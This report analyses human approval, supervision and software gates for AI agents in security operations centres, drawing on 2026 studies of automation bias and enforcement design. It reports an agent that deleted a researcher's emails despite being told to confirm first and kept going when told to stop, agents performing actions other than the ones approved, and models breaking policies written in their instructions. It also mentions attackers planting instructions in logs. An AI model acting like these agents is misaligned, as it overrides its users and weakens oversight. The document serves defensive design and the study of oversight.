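Zeltser's levels of autonomy include approval before an action, supervision during it, and an audit afterwards. Under supervision, the agent acts while an analyst watches, ready to stop it.

Products often combine different levels of human oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks outright. An agent can also announce an action and give the analyst a minute to veto it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that places this veto between asking permission and acting first.

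Supervision is only useful if the person can stop the agent in time. At QNET, Microsoft's system took the workstation off the network 26 seconds after choosing to isolate it. In early results from a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour (*RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

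### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the agent, the skill to judge it, and the standing to refuse.

An analyst who receives 300 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work. She can read the agent's summary in that time, but she can't also compare the browsers, search the helpdesk tickets and telephone the employee. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do 96 in a shift, and 300 requests would take more than three analysts. Requests also arrive in bunches, and if an attack produces 20 at once, she won't start on the last one for 95 minutes.

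Human approvers usually get their evidence from the agent, which makes it hard for them to check its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can inspect the agent's work independently. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary can tell whether its reasoning is consistent, but not whether it searched in the wrong place.

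Sometimes an approval request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 31 involved approval prompts that didn't make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to disable four administrators' accounts, one at a time. The fourth request looks just like the others, but if it concerns the last active administrator, approving it locks the company out of its own systems. The paper also cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

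Analysts have standing to refuse if their refusal takes effect and doesn't get them into trouble. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers correctly cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but the people who then acted on it didn't know it had been cancelled.

### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, measured in a survey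 a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

Many approval screens have the same flaw. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, a tired analyst has a reason to approve. The result on bonuses also gives little support to the idea that having something to lose will make an analyst check carefully.

Training might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials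 in which the AI was right. Adjusted to cover only trials in which it was wrong, they are about 8% and 18%.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. A SOC could therefore show its reviewers the agent's measured error rate for each kind of action.

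Kahn and colleagues can't establish that training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers would wrongly block a good decision.

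Professionals may do better still on familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and two gave experts a task unlike their own work. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker bias, and the four studies without bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The three groups with bias add up to ten studies, not nine, so the exact counts are unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, because online workers paid per task have good reason to accept a suggestion and move on.

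Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks the agent had mislabelled, compared with 17% without AI.

An approval step wouldn't have caught those errors anyway. An agent needs approval to lock an account but doesn't normally need it to close an alert, so the approver never sees the attacks it dismissed. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted LLMs to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks but give the approver more requests and less time for each.

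### Do explanations help?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation to people triaging alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged four alerts with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 |
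| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 |

The better explanations improved people's decisions as well as their trust. But everyone got an explanation, so the study compares only styles of explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report separate results for when the AI was wrong. If the AI was usually right, anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores.

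Written reasons carried a particular risk because novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that LLMs can give sound-looking reasoning even when they are wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately, and decided more accurately, when they had formed a hypothesis before seeing the recommendation. In the Dublin case, the approval screen could show the analyst the two sign-ins and ask for her verdict before revealing the agent's. She would need more time for each request, which she doesn't have with a queue of 300.

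### How review wears away

Reviewers who start out careful may not stay that way. One SOC manager predicted that colleagues would skip one review and then make a habit of it, and a few practitioners in the same study admitted that they didn't always verify an LLM's output. Thurner and colleagues grouped the reasons participants gave for over-reliance.

| Human factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
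|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting everything |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical thought |
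| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system |

Several of these problems get worse as the agent makes fewer mistakes. An agent that is wrong once in 20 requests regularly reminds the analyst to check, but if it is wrong only once in 2,000, she may go more than a week without seeing a mistake, even at 300 requests a day.

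Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Attackers could also wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind research described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

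Organisations that plan to give an agent more autonomy as their confidence grows may put too much weight on how often its requests are approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A manager who sees that analysts approved 99% of an agent's requests may decide that it no longer needs approval, even though the rate would be just as high if the analysts had stopped reading the requests.

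A SOC can measure the difference by adding a few requests it knows are wrong, set up so that approving them triggers no action, and counting how many the analysts refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "reliance drills" of this kind among the proposed remedies for over-reliance.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on industrial plants and aircraft, describes a deeper problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. But operators keep their skill through practice, and the machine now does the routine work that provided it. When the machine fails, the operator is out of practice and faces an unusually hard case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems,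 which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

There is some evidence of this with modern AI. Bengio and colleagues cite one study of clinicians, whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support arrived. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect in SOC analysts, but one analyst feared it, telling Thurner and colleagues that a SOC might raise a generation that can't work without LLMs, much as people have forgotten how to read paper maps.

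New analysts may be affected most, because they traditionally learn by triaging simple alerts, which are the first ones a company would give to an agent. An analyst who has not investigated many ordinary sign-ins will find it harder to recognise a strange one. A SOC can have analysts handle some alerts without AI each week, but this takes up part of the time the agent was meant to save.

### The case against approving everything

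Some security practitioners conclude that people should stop approving individual actions and instead audit the rules and limits that govern AI agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. ASIS, an association of security professionals, has published the argument that a strategy has already failed if it relies on a person spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log.

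*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues, from modelling rather than tests on people, that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer. Suppose 15 of the agent's 300 daily requests are wrong. An analyst who hurries through all 300 might catch 30% of the mistakes, or between four and five. If she reviews only the 50 riskiest requests, which include 12 of the mistakes, and has time to catch 90% of those, she catches about 11. The benefit depends on choosing the right 50. If they contain fewer than five of the mistakes, she would catch more by hurrying through all 300.

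Standing rules might also save attention, but they stopped the fewest unrequested actions in an experiment by Yan. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds went through a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. About 40% of the unrequested actions went through when people reviewed each one, 46% with the AI reviewer and 60% with the rules.

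This is weaker evidence against limits than it first appears. The participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in that group, so the main failure was still in approval. Security engineers may be more willing than these participants to choose "never", but the experiment didn't test them.

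Audits also have limits. If 5% of an agent's locks are wrong, an auditor who checks 30 at random has a 79% chance of finding at least one mistake. Missed attacks are rarer, so finding them takes a much larger sample. If about 1% of the alerts an agent closes are real, as in the earlier example of AI review, a sample of 30 has only about a one in four chance of including any. An audit also comes too late to help the employee who lost her morning or a company whose payment server went down.

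### Which actions gain most from approval

In the payment server example, the benefit of human approval depends on how accurate the approver is. If an alert is 62% likely to be real, isolating the server immediately costs an average of $76,000, while waiting ten minutes for an analyst who is always right costs about $19,000. The average cost of waiting would be higher with an analyst who stops only half of the wrongful isolations and refuses one in ten of the justified ones.

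```
damage during the wait          0.62 × $30,000          = $18,600
wrongful isolations approved    0.38 × 0.5 × $200,000   = $38,000
justified isolations refused    0.62 × 0.1 × $270,000   = $16,740

total   $73,340
```

The approval step still pays, but barely. With a slightly worse analyst, the company would do better to let the agent act.

For ordinary accounts, even a perfect analyst may not be worth waiting for. If 8% of alerts are real and a wrongful lock costs the company $100, she saves it an average of $92 per alert by preventing wrongful locks. If a thief does more than about $1,150 of damage while the request is in her queue, the delay costs more than she saves, even before counting her time.

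Approval is therefore most useful for actions that are rare, harmful when wrong and hard to undo, as long as a short wait does little harm and the analyst can learn something the agent couldn't. Before approving the isolation of a payment server, for instance, she can call the person who runs it and ask whether the strange traffic is planned maintenance. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at a 2026 conference also called for human oversight of high-risk actions. ISACA describes an emerging arrangement in which a person must cryptographically sign such an action before the agent can proceed, so the log records who approved it.

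A SOC can often split a response so that the urgent part doesn't need approval. If an agent finds malicious code running on a laptop, it can isolate the laptop at once, then ask an analyst before killing the process and losing the contents of its memory. With the laptop off the network, the analyst can take more than 96 seconds to decide.

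## Can fixed rules limit what the AI may do?

The models in *SOCpilot* often broke a policy that was in their instructions, so it is safer to enforce an agent's limits with ordinary software than to only list in its instructions which steps need approval. The agent can investigate and propose an action, but software called the gate decides whether the action may run. Only the gate, not the agent, has permission to lock accounts.

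Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built such a system and advise engineers to "keep the LLM at the periphery of a deterministic system" (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026).

### What the gate checks

In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the gate limits the model to a fixed list of actions. The model can request blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script the company has prepared. The gate then builds the command from a template for Windows, Linux or macOS. Because the model never writes the command itself, misleading text in a log can lead it to choose a bad action from the list but not to produce a command nobody foresaw. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a similar design with milder options, such as cancelling a session or only monitoring. That system starts in a dry-run mode, which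 logs the actions it would have taken.

Each action needs a target, so the gate also checks the arguments. An address must be correctly formatted, and an account name must match a real account. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) adds that the target must appear in the evidence the agent retrieved during that investigation, which would catch a target the model invented. However, the prototype makes this check only after the run, which is too late to stop the agent from blocking an invented target.

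Fixed rules can also list protected machines and accounts. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) defines an agent's permitted scope by asset, time, data sensitivity and type of action. An agent might be free to isolate test machines but need two people's approval before acting on anything customers use. Listing the accounts the agent may lock is safer than listing those it may not, because a new account that nobody has classified then goes to a person.

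Such lists are hard to get right, because an action can have effects that its name doesn't suggest. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a defender that could remove user accounts, including some that systems turned out to depend on. Another permitted action cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the SOC, so the defender no longer received alerts from that machine.

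A cap limits the damage when the same mistake affects many decisions. In the earlier example of AI review, the agent would propose about 13 locks a day, so it would rarely reach a limit of ten an hour. In the earlier case where a switch to a new VPN led to 5,000 wrongful locks, the gate would allow only ten, at a cost of about $1,000. It should then stop all automatic locks and page someone once, because 4,990 separate approval requests would be useless. An attacker could also use up the cap with ten deliberate false alarms, and the response to the next real theft would then have to wait for a person.

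The lock expires after 60 minutes. The gate runs the timer, so the lock ends even if the agent has crashed. An analyst has to review the case before the lock expires, because a thief may still have the password.

Some actions need more than a timer to undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) requires its agent to supply a rollback script with every action it proposes. But a script the agent has just written is untested. Kang and colleagues want organisations to rehearse and time each rollback, and to suspend the agent's authority if the rehearsal fails or takes too long. For account locks, a SOC could lock a test account every week and time how long the helpdesk takes to restore access.

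The gate records the proposal, the evidence, the versions of the model and the rules, the decision and the result. Kang and colleagues want this log kept where the agent can't rewrite it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording approval separately from execution, because a firewall error can stop a block that an administrator approved. Without separate records, an analyst could believe an attacker is cut off when the block has failed.

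Any case the gate can't decide goes to a person. This includes cases where the gate's information is missing or out of date, for example because the calendar of planned maintenance has stopped updating.

For account locks, the whole gate might look like this:

```
when the agent proposes a lock:
    save the proposal and the evidence the agent retrieved

    if the account does not exist or is not in the evidence:
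        reject the proposal and alert an analyst
    else if the account is not on the list of ordinary accounts
            or the gate has already locked it today:
        ask the on-call lead
    else if the gate has made 10 locks in the past hour:
        stop automatic locks and page the on-call lead
    else:
        cancel the account's sessions and lock it for 60 minutes
        confirm that the lock worked
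        ask an analyst to review it within the hour

    save the decision, the rule version and the result
```

### The two-cities sign-in, twice

Suppose the same sign-ins arrive from Dublin at 09:00 and Warsaw at 09:20. This time the agent finds no ticket about a gateway, and it sees that someone registered a new authentication method at 09:23. At 09:25 it proposes locking the account. The table shows what happens to that proposal if the account belongs to an ordinary employee and if it belongs to an administrator.

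| Check | Ordinary employee | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A lock is on the list | The same |
| Argument | The account exists and appears in both sign-in records | The same |
| Protected accounts | On the list of ordinary accounts, so the gate may act | Not on the list, so the gate asks the on-call lead |
| Cap | Third lock this hour, out of ten | Doesn't count, because a person decides |
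| Expiry | The lock ends at 10:25 | The lead sets the end time |
| Undo | The helpdesk can unlock it, and rehearsed this on Monday | Another administrator has to unlock it |
| Record | Evidence, rule version, result | The same, plus the lead's name and decision |
| Person | An analyst reviews the lock before 10:25 | The lead approves or refuses before anything happens |

The administrator's case goes to a person because a mistake could stop other people's work and the company may need that administrator to deal with the attack. Before approving, the lead should check that another administrator can still sign in. The gate could count the active administrators itself, which would prevent an agent from locking them all out one by one.

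Waiting is also more dangerous here, because a thief with an administrator's account can do more damage. Kang and colleagues suggest smaller steps for such cases, including an extra identity check. The gate could require one immediately, provided it accepts only authentication methods registered before that morning, since the thief may control the one registered at 09:23.

### What four systems have measured

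Four systems from 2026 use versions of this design, but their tests measured different parts of it.

| System | What the AI may request | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbieri and colleagues | Block one network destination | 18 runs of one simulated attack | 13 blocks, four rejected reports, one decision not to act |
| *SOCpilot* | Five response steps, for an analyst to review | 200 real incidents, 800 AI plans | The gate removed 466 unapproved steps |
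| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Four kinds of lookup, then a verdict | Eight days of login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory | 91% precision; found 87% of attack events |
| Koutidis and colleagues | Six kinds of action | 54 alerts from three simulated attacks | 41 proposals, none executed |

Only Barbieri and colleagues let the AI's proposals change the course of an attack. In their system, an agent consists of three files: a manifest that lists what the agent may request and how many searches it may run, a prompt, and facts about the network. In 13 runs, a block stopped the attack at the first machine, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In the other five runs, the attacker reached seven machines and took four files.

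Four of those five failures happened because the model didn't submit its report in the required form. One model had produced eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the gate rejected that answer. A strict gate prevents action on a garbled request, but here it also meant that nobody stopped the attack. A rejected proposal should therefore at least alert an analyst. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in only two. Another 18 planned runs never started because the AI providers rejected the requests, so a SOC would also need a fallback for when a provider rejects a request.

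These runs can't measure how often the agents would block something harmless, because every run contained an attack. The prototype also has no way to make blocks expire or to require approval from several people.

*SOCpilot*, from much the same team, is the most direct test of a gate. It used incidents from a financial-sector SOC and let the models propose collecting evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking an address or restoring a computer. Isolation and restoration needed approval. All the plans used only listed actions, but the gate changed 56% of them, removing 431 restorations and 35 isolations.

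*SOCpilot* also reports that these removals didn't reduce the plans' coverage of what human analysts had done. This offers limited reassurance, because the number of removed steps matches the number of restorations and isolations that the analysts had not carried out. The gate apparently removed only those, so coverage couldn't fall. The public data also contained no real approval records, so a supervisor might have approved some of the removed steps. No plan triggered *SOCpilot*'s two other rules, one requiring containment in certain cases and one requiring evidence collection before restoration.

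Vallabhaneni and colleagues mainly measured detection. Their AI chooses which source to query next, and a fixed rule prevents it from giving a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. The system takes a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation with an explanation. The timing stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, although the paper's summary describes it as a full cycle including human approval.

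The paper also describes rollback scripts, a simulated copy of the network for trying out actions, and a kill switch, but gives no test results for any of them. The paper is unclear about when the system needs approval. One passage requires a person to click to approve every change to the network, while another allows reversible containment to run automatically.

In Koutidis and colleagues' test, the situation closest to the two-cities case was a set of fourteen alerts about someone misusing a valid account. The model responded with four proposals to block the attacker's address but never proposed disabling the account, so the attacker could have signed in again from another address. In another case, the model proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. According to the paper, the argument check would have rejected that target, but every proposal needed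 manual approval and no command ran.

They also put a filter around the model to catch instructions that attackers plant in logs. It caught 189 of 200 and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But it raised the median time for a call to the model from 0.3 to 14 seconds on their test computer. They consider this delay acceptable when a person reviews the action, but too long for decisions such as whether to let someone sign in.

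### Allowed but not warranted

The design's main weakness is that the gate can check whether an action is allowed but not whether the facts justify it. Each of the four address blocks was on the list of allowed actions and had a valid target, so a gate would have let it through, although it was the wrong response to a stolen account. Similarly, if the Dublin employee's traffic comes through a client's gateway and the agent misses that explanation, its request to lock her account passes every check and the gate locks it.

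The company could require stronger evidence before a lock, such as both a rented server and a new authentication method. But each such requirement is a rule about when a lock is justified, and if the company adds enough of them, the gate becomes the scoring script that the agent was meant to improve on.

Requiring high confidence from the model may not help either. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI triage in a simulated company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. Its specially trained models reported 90% confidence in every answer because all their training examples contained that figure. A rule that required 90% confidence would have approved everything they proposed.

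Canale also measured what happens when a model's verdicts trigger containment automatically. The automatic system contained 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes, while human review of every alert contained 32, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automation cut daily reviews from 76 to six, but two of its 16 actions a day hit something harmless. By the earlier cost thresholds, this accuracy is sufficient for locking accounts and borderline for isolating a payment server when an analyst is available. But the simulation had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would see, so a larger share of the actions would be wrong at a real company.

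### The attacks an agent dismisses

Alerts that the AI dismisses never reach a gate on enforcement or a human approver. In one of Canale's experiments, the earlier detection stages found 39 attacks. AI triage then closed every alert for 12 to 17 of them, depending on the model, so those attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

Fixed rules can limit this too, if closing an alert also has to pass the gate. Canale let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With the weaker model, this reduced lost attacks from 17 to 11. In his complete design, high-risk alerts skip the model and go to analysts. The detection stage found 127 attacks, 102 of which reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and lost none of them. On three newly generated simulations, it lost four of 23.

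Improving how the AI investigates can also help. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the multi-agent system AIDA escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier designs had missed.

Neither remedy helps if no alert appears. Canale's complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types, but only 14 of 81 attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for.

### Who maintains the gate?

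Someone has to keep the lists current. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented incidents. In the first, an agent detects a server renaming files in bulk and isolates it as suspected ransomware. The server is in the middle of an approved migration, but the gate has no record of it. In the second, clocks drift apart during maintenance and many people's login codes fail. An agent with authority over every account treats this as an attack and revokes everyone's access, because the gate doesn't cap the number of accounts affected. Kang and colleagues propose requiring a person's approval whenever information about planned changes is missing.

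A gate should need less of the upkeep that makes playbooks expensive, because its limits are set for each kind of action, while a playbook needs a branch for each kind of incident. If attackers find a new way to steal sessions, the limits on locking an account can stay the same. The limits need updating when the company changes, for example when it hires an administrator or moves a server.

### Is the sceptic half right?

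A short, readable script once again locks the account, and the company can prove that the script never makes more than ten locks an hour. The sceptic was right that enforcement doesn't need AI. A company that lets a model call the lock function directly loses that guarantee and gains very little.

The sceptic may be right about the investigation too for ordinary accounts, because in the earlier example it was cheaper to lock every account the travel rule flagged than to have AI review the alerts first.

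Canale's results weaken the claim that AI adds only uncertainty. He ran his complete system with and without a language model. Without one, the system's rules and statistical baselines found 61% of the attacks and raised 17.8 false alarms a day. With Gemini 4 deciding only the cases that the fixed policy left to it, the system found the same 61% with 5.8 false alarms a day. This is close to the comparison a sceptic would want, although it was a simulation and the model missed a few attacks in the later runs.

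Canale's results also partly support the sceptic, because the largest improvement came from the stages before the model. In one simulated company, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it followed a simpler detection system and 67% when it followed a better one that linked related accounts and machines. The number of false alarms was the same.

### One row of Zeltser's matrix

Somebody has to make the decisions before the gate can enforce them. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix records five decisions for each workflow, in a single row. Three of his five classes of action apply here: reading, writing (changes the AI can reverse by itself) and deleting (changes it can't). The row below is for the two-cities alert, and its limits are invented.

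| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read L4: searches sign-in logs, tickets and shared documents. Write L3: locks ordinary accounts for 60 minutes, at most ten an hour. Delete L3: cancels the sessions of those accounts. For administrators' accounts, Write and Delete are L2 |
| Accountable person | The security chief |
| Gate | The on-call lead approves any action on an administrator's account. An analyst reviews every other lock within the hour and can release it |
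| Residual risk and safeguard | An innocent employee loses up to an hour, so a telephone line restores access within minutes. The agent may dismiss a real theft, so analysts recheck a sample of closed alerts each week without seeing its verdict |
| What reopens the decision | More than 50 wrongful locks in a week, a theft that the agent dismissed, or a new version of the model. The row expires after six months |

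In Zeltser's matrix, "gate" means the point where a person can approve, override or reverse an action, not the software that enforces the limits. The company expects about five wrongful locks a day, or 35 a week, so the figure of 50 leaves some room for chance variation.

Cancelling a session counts as a deletion because the agent can't restore it, even though the employee only has to sign in again. When an agent reads text that outsiders can influence, Zeltser advises either requiring approval for costly or irreversible actions or setting tighter limits. This agent reads helpdesk tickets, which a thief could write, so the short lock and the hourly cap matter even if the agent has been accurate so far.

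The row has no effect until the permissions in the company's systems match it. Zeltser recommends giving the agent a separate identity for each workflow, so that a broad permission in one doesn't carry over to another. The agent also mustn't gain authority by passing a request to a second agent that has more. He suggests regularly comparing a sample of rows with the actual settings, because they can stop matching over time.

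Unlocking the employee's account reverses one action, but the agent can still repeat the mistake. Preventing that requires reopening the row. If the security chief forgets to renew the row after six months, every level above L2 drops to L2, and a person has to approve each lock and even each search of the logs. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient so that the chief soon reviews the agent's record and decides whether it should keep its authority.
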